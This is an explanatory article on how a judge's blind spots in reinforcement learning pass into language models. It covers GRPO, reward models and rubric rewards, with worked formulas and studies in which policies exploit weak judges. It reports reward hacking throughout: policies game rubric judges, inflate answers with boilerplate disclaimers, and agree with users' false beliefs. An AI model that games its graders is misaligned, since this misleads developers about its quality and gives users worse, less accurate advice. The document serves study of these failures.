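# When a Supervisor's Blind Spots Carry Over to the Model It Trains

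## How a supervisor's judgements reach the model it trains

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. After this training, it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

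A second phase, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant. It needs a supervisor, which is a source of judgements about which answers are good. The supervisor may be a person, another AI model or a short program that compares an answer with a key. All of them make mistakes. A rater in a hurry skips the footnotes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, gives the example of a program that compares text and may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Some of these errors turn up in the trained model, while others have almost no effect on it. The difference depends on how a judgement gets into the model.

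### Labels to imitate, scores to maximize

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For any prompt (the user's question or request), the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training changes those probabilities, and a supervisor can influence how they change in two ways.

A supervisor's judgements can reach the model through imitation or reinforcement learning. In imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning, the supervisor writes or selects answers, called labels, and training makes the student model more likely to produce those exact words. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own answers and a judge scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The judge grades the policy's answers but never provides a good answer itself.

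*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced a widely used reinforcement learning method, describes imitation and reinforcement learning with a single formula. In it, a coefficient sets how strongly, and in which direction, each training example pushes the probability of an answer. The coefficient is 1 for every label in imitation, good or bad, while in reinforcement learning it depends on the score and can be negative.

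How a supervisor's mistakes reach the student also depends on who writes the answers. If a labeller writes down the wrong dose of a medicine, the student trains towards that dose even if it would never have suggested it. If a judge scores the student's own answers, the judge's mistake has no effect until the student produces an answer that the judge scores wrongly. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show how strict this condition can be by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the line in about 3.5% of its samples, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. Partial credit for near misses can get round this, so the limit comes from all-or-nothing scoring, not from reinforcement learning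 itself. Imitation does not copy every mistake either. A strong student that trains on a weaker model's labels can end up more accurate than its teacher, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization.

Developers usually combine the two. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, begins with about a million examples to imitate, most of them written by other AI models such as GPT-4o. It continues with about a million pairs of answers, each labelled with the preferred answer, and ends with reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. The starting policy of each stage, which is the model just before that stage, therefore already carries whatever the earlier supervisors got wrong.

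### Where the scores come from

With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. With AI feedback, an AI model supplies the preferences or scores instead, and the training is called RLAIF. Automatic checkers compare a final answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this works only for tasks with a clear right answer. Rubrics extend scoring to other tasks by giving each prompt a list of weighted criteria, which an AI model marks individually as met or not.

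The reward model deserves a little more detail, because it shows how a rater's habit becomes a number. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual method. It assumes that raters prefer answer *y* to answer *y′* with probability

σ( *r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*) ),

where *r* is the score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds. Training then looks for the scores that best fit the choices people made. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the best-fitting scores are higher for agreement, and no later stage of the calculation asks whether the raters were right.

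A rubric score is simpler to calculate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that adds the weight of the desirable criteria an answer meets to the weight of the undesirable ones it avoids, then divides the sum by the total weight.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In a hypothetical example, a developer is training a medical assistant, the policy, to answer health questions, with another AI model as judge. The prompt asks how much of a medicine to give a 20-kilogram child when the leaflet prescribes 5 milligrams per kilogram. The right answer is 100 milligrams.

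The policy writes several answers to this one prompt. Four will do here; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Suppose the judge gives them 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. GRPO turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the advantages are roughly 0.15, 0.76, 0.76 and −1.68. The training step then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how far a single step can go. The process then repeats with the next prompts.

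Only score differences within the group affect training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if the judge gives all four answers the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, however many of the answers were wrong. The calculation is the same whether or not the scores are accurate. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives (bad answers that it passes).

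Most recipes add a penalty on distance from the starting policy. Training then maximizes

average score − β × distance,

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the policy's current answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is now than it was at the start. A large β holds the policy close to where it began and a small β lets it chase the score. The penalty protects fluency and other abilities that the score does not measure. It contains no information about which departures are good ones, so it holds back a real improvement and the exploitation of a judge's mistake by the same rule. How far training pushes the policy towards high scores in spite of this restraint is the optimization pressure, which also grows with the number of steps.

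### Ignored, mis-scored and rewarded

A blind spot is a quality of answers that the supervisor doesn't score or label as its designers want. In Gupta and Joshi's example, a checker that accepts a correct result based on faulty reasoning is wrong if its designers want valid reasoning, but not if they care only about the result.

The medical assistant's judge has three blind spots. It never looks at whether a cited source is accurate. It tries to check doses but sometimes misreads them. And it gives higher scores to a confident tone, whether or not the evidence warrants confidence. Say it awards 0.6 for a dose it takes to be right and 0.2 for sounding sure, while a correct judge would award 0.6 for the right dose, 0.4 for an accurate source and nothing for tone. The four answers might then have looked like this:

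| Answer | Dose | Cited source | Tone | Judge's score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 mg, right | accurate | cautious | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 100 mg, right | invented | confident | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 1,000 mg, ten times too much | invented | confident | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 50 mg, half the right dose | accurate | cautious | 0 | 0.4 |

Answer A has no errors but is barely reinforced. Answer C would poison the child, yet this step reinforces it as strongly as B. With the correct scores, A would have had the highest advantage in the group and C the lowest. One group doesn't determine what the policy learns, which also depends on how often the error recurs. The judge may never misread a zero again, or it may misread every dose in a certain format.

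Source accuracy is an *ignored quality* here because it has no effect of its own on the score. If A's citation were replaced with an invented one and nothing else changed, A would still get 0.6. Ignored qualities are common with automatic checkers. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn questions into database queries, where the usual checker runs the query and compares the result with the expected one. A model asked for the number of female students may include a table of courses that the question does not need. The count is still correct, so the query gets full marks, though it is slower and will break more easily when the database changes.

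Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues measure a reward's sensitivity to an error as the difference between the average reward of answers that contain the error and the average reward of those that don't. This difference can exist even when the error itself has no effect on the reward. In the table, answers with invented sources average 0.8 and those with accurate sources average 0.3, although the judge never opened a citation, because the invented sources happen to come with a confident tone. During training, a correlation like this can cause drift, which is a change in a quality the judge ignores.

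The dose is a *mis-scored quality*, one the judge tries to assess and sometimes gets wrong. Unwarranted confidence is a *rewarded flaw*, an undesirable feature that raises the score.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for GRPO in which a separate judge model checks, one criterion at a time, whether an answer contains what the rubric calls for. The judge can mark a criterion wrongly, and a quality that no criterion mentions may not count. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell these two failures apart. They have a panel of stronger models apply the same rubric to the same answers, which isolates the training judge's mistakes. They also compare verdicts reached with the rubric against verdicts from strong models that judge the answer as a whole, which shows what the rubric leaves out.

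### Worse than what?

A supervisor's blind spot about a quality *passes through* when the trained policy ends up worse on that quality than it would have under a supervisor who judged it correctly. It *washes out* when the policy ends up about as good. Both definitions compare two training runs that start from the same policy and differ only in the supervision. For imitation, the run with correct supervision uses corrected labels.

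The more obvious comparison, between the trained model and the starting policy, can lead to a different conclusion. Suppose the medical assistant invents a fifth of its sources both before and after training. It has got no worse, but a judge that checked sources might have brought the figure close to zero, in which case the blind spot prevented nearly all of that improvement.

Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues reproduce this in a simulation of GRPO. Their simulated policy starts with an unnecessary or faulty table join in 20% of queries. When these errors never alter the query result, a reward based only on results leaves the rate at 20% after 2,000 steps. Another type of error, which usually does alter the result, falls to 0.4% in the same runs. Adding a detector for join errors to the reward removes them too. In a variant where three in ten join errors alter the result, their rate drops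 to 5.4% by step 500 under the results-only reward, against 2.1% with the detector. The before-and-after comparison shows a large improvement here but misses the gap between the two rewards, which more training might close. The simulated policy consists of two error probabilities, so it can't show how often real models behave this way.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested this with real models, training two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems with AI judges that saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. With the strongest judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 61% of held-out problems both before training and after 150 steps, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 78%. When Wang repeated the training with a gold reward, a trusted score that here came from the answer key, the same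 policy reached 65%. On a larger set of 500 problems, its gain was 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. Training with the AI judge therefore missed a gain of perhaps four or five points.

The half-billion-parameter policy also stayed level under the strongest judge, at 33%. But the gold reward did not detectably help it either. The gain on 500 problems was 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9. The two policies look alike when only their scores before and after training are compared, but comparison with the control runs shows a cost for the larger policy and none that Wang could detect in 150 steps for the smaller one. These figures are rough because each policy had only two control runs, and longer training might separate the smaller policy's results as well.

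The two ways of measuring are easy to convert into each other. Because both runs begin at the same point, the harm from a blind spot equals the improvement under a correct judge minus the improvement under the actual one. This conversion is useful because theoretical results, such as the covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues derive, often describe change from the starting point.

A correct judge is hard to get in practice. Mathematics has answer keys, but nobody has a judge without blind spots for open-ended medical advice, which is why Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, treat the true reward as something that training cannot consult directly. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted score beside the training score. The trusted score measures how good the policy has become, but developers need a second run to learn how good it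 would have become under better supervision. Mahmoud and colleagues come close to this comparison for medicine and science. They train the same policy with identical settings under a weak and a strong judge, and measure both results with a panel of three leading models, which they describe as a stronger reference and not as the truth.

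## When a scoring error changes behaviour

Comparing two training runs shows how much harm a blind spot does, but only after a developer has completed both. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula that predicts the change in any behaviour from a sample of the starting policy's answers and the judge's scores for them. They use it to study agreement with users' false beliefs, which they trace to biased raters and test in experiments. A developer can estimate the harm by applying the formula to a judge with the blind spot and a judge without it, then taking the difference between the two predictions.

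### The starting policy, reweighted

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) the judge's score for it. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average score under π − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀).

This is the objective from the previous section, except that Shapira and colleagues write the weight of the penalty as 1/β. From here on, a large β means a weak penalty and strong optimization pressure.

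If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best policy would be

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(β*r*) over the starting policy's answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. At β = 4, an answer that scores 1 has about 55 times the weight of an answer that scores 0.

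To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the score:

*r*(*y*) = (1/β) × [ log( π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ) + log Z ].

Putting this expression into the objective turns it into

(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π, π\*).

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest at π = π\*.

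Now let *g*(*y*) be any behaviour that someone can measure in an answer, for instance 1 if it cites an invented source and 0 if it doesn't. Write E for an average over the starting policy's answers. The trained policy's average of *g* is E(*g* × exp(β*r*)) / Z. Subtracting the starting average, E(*g*), and remembering that Z is E(exp(β*r*)), gives

change in *g* = [ E(*g* × exp(β*r*)) − E(*g*) × E(exp(β*r*)) ] / Z = Cov(*g*, exp(β*r*)) / Z.

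The expression in square brackets is a covariance. It is positive when answers with more of *g* tend to have larger weights, and negative when they tend to have smaller ones. The formula does not depend on whether *g* is desirable or whether the judge was trying to assess it.

For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance takes a simpler form. Let *p* be the share of starting answers that have the behaviour, *m*₁ the average weight exp(β*r*) among them, and *m*₀ the average weight among the rest. Then

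change in share = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / Z.

An equivalent version is often easier to use: training multiplies the odds of the behaviour, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *m*₁/*m*₀.

When β is small, exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change is approximately

β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (mean score with the behaviour − mean score without it).

A developer can estimate this by sampling answers and comparing the average score of those that contain the error with the average score of those that don't. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues call the difference the reward's sensitivity to the error. Under weak optimisation pressure, its sign shows whether the error rate will rise or fall.

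Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of this result that holds for pressure of any strength. As β rises, *g* changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score under the current policy. A gap measured on the starting policy can therefore go out of date as the policy changes.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose the medical assistant's judge is lenient on questions about children and adds 0.3 to the score of every answer about the 20-kilogram child. This multiplies both Z and every answer's weight by exp(0.3β), so the factor cancels and each answer's probability stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves more generally that two scores have the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Leniency therefore does no harm as long as the judge is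 equally lenient towards all answers to a prompt.

GRPO gets the same cancellation by subtracting the group's mean score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company Reflection trained a 501-billion-parameter model, gives an example. Reflection's judge compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from another model, and such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Reflection used the same order for every comparison on a given prompt, so that all the answers in a group had the same advantage or disadvantage. The cancellation is exact only if the bias adds the same amount to each answer's score. Reflection's judge used a five-level scale, so the bias could not raise the score of an answer already at the top.

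For the same reason, a developer has to compute the covariance among answers to each prompt before averaging it over prompts. Suppose the assistant is cheerful about colds and sober about cancer, and the judge scores answers about colds more generously. If the developer pools answers to thousands of such prompts, cheerful answers will score higher on average. But if cheerful and sober answers to the same prompt score equally well, the formula predicts no change in cheerfulness.

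### A flaw in one answer out of twenty

Suppose 5% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt contain some flaw, such as an invented source. Half the answers are otherwise good and score 1, and the other half are bad and score 0. Training's effect on the flaw depends on how the flaw relates to the score.

If the judge ignores the flaw and it is equally common in good and bad answers, *m*₁ equals *m*₀ and the share stays at 5% under any pressure. Now suppose that the judge still ignores the flaw, but 8% of the good answers contain it and only 2% of the bad ones. Training favours good answers and carries the flaw along with them. At β = 4, a good answer has a weight of 54.6 and a bad one a weight of 1, so the flaw's new share is

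(0.08 × 54.6 + 0.02 × 1) / (54.6 + 1) = 7.9%.

Finally, suppose the flaw is again equally common in good and bad answers but earns a bonus of 0.5. The bonus multiplies the flaw's odds by exp(0.5β). At β = 4 that is a factor of 7.4, which raises the odds from 0.053 to 0.39 and the share to 28%.

| β | Good answers | Flaw: ignored, independent of quality | Flaw: ignored, commoner in good answers | Flaw: earns a bonus of 0.5 |
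|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 98% | 5% | 7.9% | 28% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5% | 8.0% | 89% |

At β = 1, drift and reward produce similar flaw rates, 6.4% and 8.0%. They separate later because drift can't raise the rate above 8%, which is how common the flaw was among good answers at the start. Under drift, a good answer scores the same with or without the flaw, so the rate levels off once nearly all answers are good. The bonus has no such limit, because a flawed answer always scores more than an equally good answer without the flaw.

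Drift can also help by reducing a flaw the judge doesn't check for. If the flaw had appeared in 2% of good answers and 8% of bad ones, the same training would have cut it to 2.1% at β = 4.

If a correct judge deducted 0.5 for the flaw, the share of answers with the flaw would fall to about 1% at β = 4, whether or not the flaw was more common in good answers. With the blind spot, the share is higher than that by about 4 percentage points where the flaw stayed at 5%, 7 points where it drifted and 27 points where it earned the bonus.

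### Behaviours at the extremes

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a behaviour in half of all answers, 0.0475 for one in 5% and 0.001 for one in 0.1%. At β = 4, the bonus of 0.5 that raised a flaw from 5% of answers to 28% raises one from 0.1% to only 0.7%. Behaviours in nearly all answers are just as hard to change. At the same β, a deduction of 0.5 lowers a flaw from 99.9% of answers to only 99.3%, because there are so few flawless answers to favour. A correct judge would therefore do little better than a blind one at either extreme, however bad the flaw is.

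Even when *p*(1 − *p*) is small, strong pressure can still change a behaviour's share a lot. At β = 10, the same bonus raises the flaw's share from 0.1% to 13%. Only a share of exactly 0% or 100% stays the same at every β, because reweighting can't create an answer that the starting policy never gives.

Researchers disagree about how strictly this limit applies to real models. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. It proves that when a judge scores only outcomes, any post-training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many scored answers to improve much on its starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mostly concentrated the model on answers it could already give, but when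 applied directly to checkpoints from pre-training, it also raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts would succeed. Both papers study correct solutions, but a model faces the same obstacle when it has to discover an exploit.

### Real training and the ideal optimum

The derivation assumes that training can set every probability independently and runs until it reaches the optimum. Real networks have limited capacity, and developers stop training when the budget runs out or the results look good enough.

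The formula implies that if a new score is a weighted sum of old ones, its optimal policy can be found by taking each old score's optimal policy, raising its change from the starting policy to the power of that score's weight, and multiplying these changes together. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested this in *PoEM*. They trained small models on single rewards, combined them in this way without further training, and compared the result with a model trained on the combined reward. The prediction errors were often comparable to the difference between two training runs with the same reward. This is good evidence that trained models move in roughly the direction the formula predicts, although it predicted the distance less reliably. Some of the training recipes discard the scale of the scores, and for those they also tested a version that rescales the combined change. They compared averages,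 such as accuracy and answer length, so their results don't show how well the formula predicts rare failures.

GRPO is one of the recipes that discard scale. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out its stationary policies, meaning those that further training would leave unchanged. With β again as the inverse of the penalty weight, these policies satisfy

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) / (1 − β*a*(*y*)),

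where *a*(*y*) is the expected advantage of answer *y* minus the average advantage under the trained policy. The exponential has gone, partly because GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation and partly because its penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. If developers changed both features, the exponential form would return.

The difference can be very large. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the flawed one starts at 5%. At β = 4, the exponential formula raises the flawed answer to 28% if it scores 0.5 more than the other, but only to 5.2% if it scores 0.01 more. Vojnovic and Yun's solution for large groups gives 95% in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the score difference. When answers also differ in other ways that affect the score, the standard deviation is larger and a tiny bonus has less effect.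 The qualitative results still hold. A shared offset cancels, and an ignored quality that is independent of the score does not change. But the percentages in the table above are not forecasts for a GRPO run.

Most runs stop before reaching the optimum, so the path to it also matters. In the ideal formula, a bonus raises a behaviour's share at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) as β increases. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simplified model of GRPO, the rate per training step is proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]², divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The extra factor arises because the policy seldom produces a rare behaviour for the judge to reinforce. For the same spread of scores, the share of a flaw at 5% changes about 28 times more slowly than that of a flaw at 50%, compared with about five times more slowly in the ideal formula. A short run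 may therefore leave a rare flaw's share almost unchanged, even when the flaw would be very common at the optimum.

Training can also stall because the judge gives different answers nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that when scores vary little across the starting policy's answers, the parameters stay close to their initial values for a long time. Their result applies to the plain objective, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

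Reflection found that a simple equation for the path was useful in practice. In the equation, as in Rad and colleagues' result, behaviours that score better than the alternatives become more common, those that score worse become rarer, and those with no advantage stay at their initial frequency. Reflection measured frequencies and advantages on a few dozen groups of answers before reinforcement learning began, and fitted a single learning constant to one completed run. A version of the equation for the score itself then predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a prediction based only on the best results the model could already reach in several attempts. That correlation is for scores rather than misbehaviours, but with the same constant, Reflection could also predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under a changed reward. It used such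 predictions to suppress formulaic answer templates and needless formatting.

### A judge that changes, and answers that are rare

The formula contains one fixed score function, but developers often replace or adjust their judges during a project. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks, on answers from its latest checkpoints, and used them to recalibrate its judges. The raters' main priority shifted from covering every part of the question, for early, weak checkpoints, to staying focused, for later ones. At the ideal optimum only the last judge would matter, because π\* depends only on the starting policy and the current score. A run that stops earlier can still have habits that a previous judge rewarded.

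Rad and colleagues note that even if a judge never changes, its error rates may drift during training because the policy gives it different answers. The covariance formula allows for this in principle, since it includes the score of every possible answer, but a developer estimates the covariance from a sample, which can miss the answers that matter most.

The exponential weight makes this a serious problem. At high β, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a behaviour with the higher average score first grows and then shrinks, because a small fraction of the answers without it score higher still. The reverse case is more dangerous for a developer. Suppose that 5% of answers contain a flaw and that all the answers without it score 1. Of the flawed answers, 99% score 0, while 1% happen on a trick that scores 3. Flawed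 answers average only 0.03, so weak pressure reduces them:

| β | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with the flaw | 5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 18% | 61% |

The trick appears in one starting answer out of 2,000. A developer who scored 500 answers would have a 78% chance of never seeing it, and would conclude from the average scores that training would remove the flaw. An early checkpoint would seem to confirm this.

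The reversal doesn't depend on the ideal optimum, since it also occurs in best-of-N selection, where the model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in a behaviour *g* is exactly N × Cov(*g*, *U*^(N−1)), where *U* is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, the weight *U*^(N−1) also concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. In the example, the flaw falls to 0.8% with 16 answers but reaches 39% with 1,000.

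The problem can get worse when scores have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare. It shows that some policies can then reach arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the starting model, despite the KL penalty. Z is infinite in such cases, so the reweighting formula doesn't describe any policy. This failure does not occur with light-tailed errors. A judge that scores from 0 to 1 also avoids it, because no answer can have more than exp(β) times the weight of another. However, a trick that scores 1 among answers that mostly score 0.3 can still reverse a trend.

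### Lessons from other prompts

The derivation assumes that training on one prompt has no effect on the answers to another. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a behaviour rewarded on some prompts can become more common on others where its covariance with the score is zero or negative. It can even appear on prompts where the starting policy never showed it.

Reflection ran into this problem. Some of its training tasks required the model to use software tools for a simulated user who withheld some of the information it needed, so the model was right to ask follow-up questions. After training on these tasks, it also began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversations. No estimate made from the conversational prompts alone would have predicted this. Reflection added two graders to the reward for conversations, one that penalized unnecessary content such as follow-up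 questions and one that penalized withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. It weighted each penalty by how often its grader agreed with human labels. After this change, the model asked fewer unnecessary questions.

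## Qualities the judge does not score

The reweighting formula predicts that a quality will stay at its starting level if it neither affects the score nor correlates with anything that does. By contrast, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that under certain conditions an optimizer pushes every quality its objective omits to the lowest possible level. Both results can be right because they rest on different assumptions. Which one better describes a language model depends on the quality.

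### How omitted qualities lose out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a designer who cares about many attributes of the world but can put only some of them into the objective, which they call the proxy. The argument has five premises:

- More of any attribute is better for the designer.
- The attributes draw on a shared, limited resource. Once it runs out, the optimizer can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
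- The proxy depends only on the attributes it mentions, and it rises whenever one of them rises.
- The optimizer continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.
- Each attribute has a floor, and the floor of at least one omitted attribute is very low.

When the optimizer can no longer raise the proxy, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource without reducing the proxy. The optimizer could then raise the proxy by using that resource on an attribute the proxy includes.

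This need not be bad overall, since the gains elsewhere might outweigh it. Under a second theorem, however, if moving far enough in any direction always leads to an impossible or undesirable state, the designer's utility eventually falls below any given level, provided the floor is low enough. Diminishing returns can create this situation, because each further gain in a mentioned attribute adds less utility while the sacrifice it requires takes away more.

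Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, with diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the optimizer shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four values are 5, then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, so the designers can't tell from it that the true utility has started to fall.

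The result no longer holds if the optimizer has to keep every omitted attribute constant, because any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that designers can make steady progress by regularly updating the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at the time. This requires the optimizer to move slowly compared with the updates, and to sacrifice an omitted attribute only when it uses the resource this frees.

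### Which premises hold for a language model

The premise that qualities compete for a shared resource holds for only some of them. A complete answer takes longer to read than a short one, so completeness competes directly with concision. But an accurate citation takes no more space than an invented one, so a judge that ignores sources creates no pressure to invent them, though accuracy could still drift.

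A rubric score also stops rising once an answer meets every criterion. After that, sacrificing an omitted quality gains nothing.

Complete optimization is the premise that fits least well. When training penalizes distance from the starting policy, sacrificing an omitted quality is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than it adds to the penalty. Training can therefore end with that quality well above its minimum. The drift calculation in the previous section had a similar limit, since the flaw never became more common than it already was among good answers.

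The penalty helps keep omitted attributes constant, which is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, though it doesn't single those attributes out. An experiment with medical answers shows that large changes are still possible when the penalty has a small weight.

### Better scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO, with a penalty weight of 0.01, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they trained the policy once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. They compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92% in both fields.

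Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate. Under the weak judge it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end about two thirds of the apparent new progress in medicine was false. Under the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Under the weak medical judge, the rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to small models.

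Mahmoud and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because the panel has to be unanimous. But the panel makes mistakes too. The strong judge matched medical experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the errors attributed to the judge may be the panel's.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but didn't state, or for a claim without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related concept or a mention of the general topic in place of the exact claim.

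The policy trained under the weak judge also did worse on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without the panel. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to give the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. It tracked the panel's scores within each run, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, it stopped shrinking or grew again while the training score was still rising.

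In all these failures, the judge misapplies criteria that are in the rubric. To study what the rubrics omit, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge with answers from the starting policy. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they did not.

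They also rated both policies' answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training under a stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in science under the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the policy it started from.

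If the panel's overall rating is the right measure of quality, the loss of about one point is a minimum estimate of the harm. A policy trained to its optimum under a correct judge can't score lower on average than it did at the start, because staying at the starting policy is always an option and incurs no penalty. Training with a correct judge would probably have raised the score, which would make the harm larger than the measured loss.

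The detection method that compares answers with and without the rubric did not detect this decline. Under the strong judges, its reading kept improving until the end of training. This is expected because the method measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, including its omissions.

### Why completeness crowded out the rest

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric criteria by what they require of an answer. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or other undesirable content made up 8.6%. Factual correctness did count, but criteria that required the judge to check whether statements were true made up only 3.6% of the weight.

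Adding material is the easiest way to gain points under such a rubric, because an extra fact may match a criterion and rarely loses points if it doesn't. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while its performance on the other criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers. The policy included 26% of those the rubrics called for before training and 60% after. Yet the panel's safety rating did not improve, which suggests that many of the new disclaimers were boilerplate.

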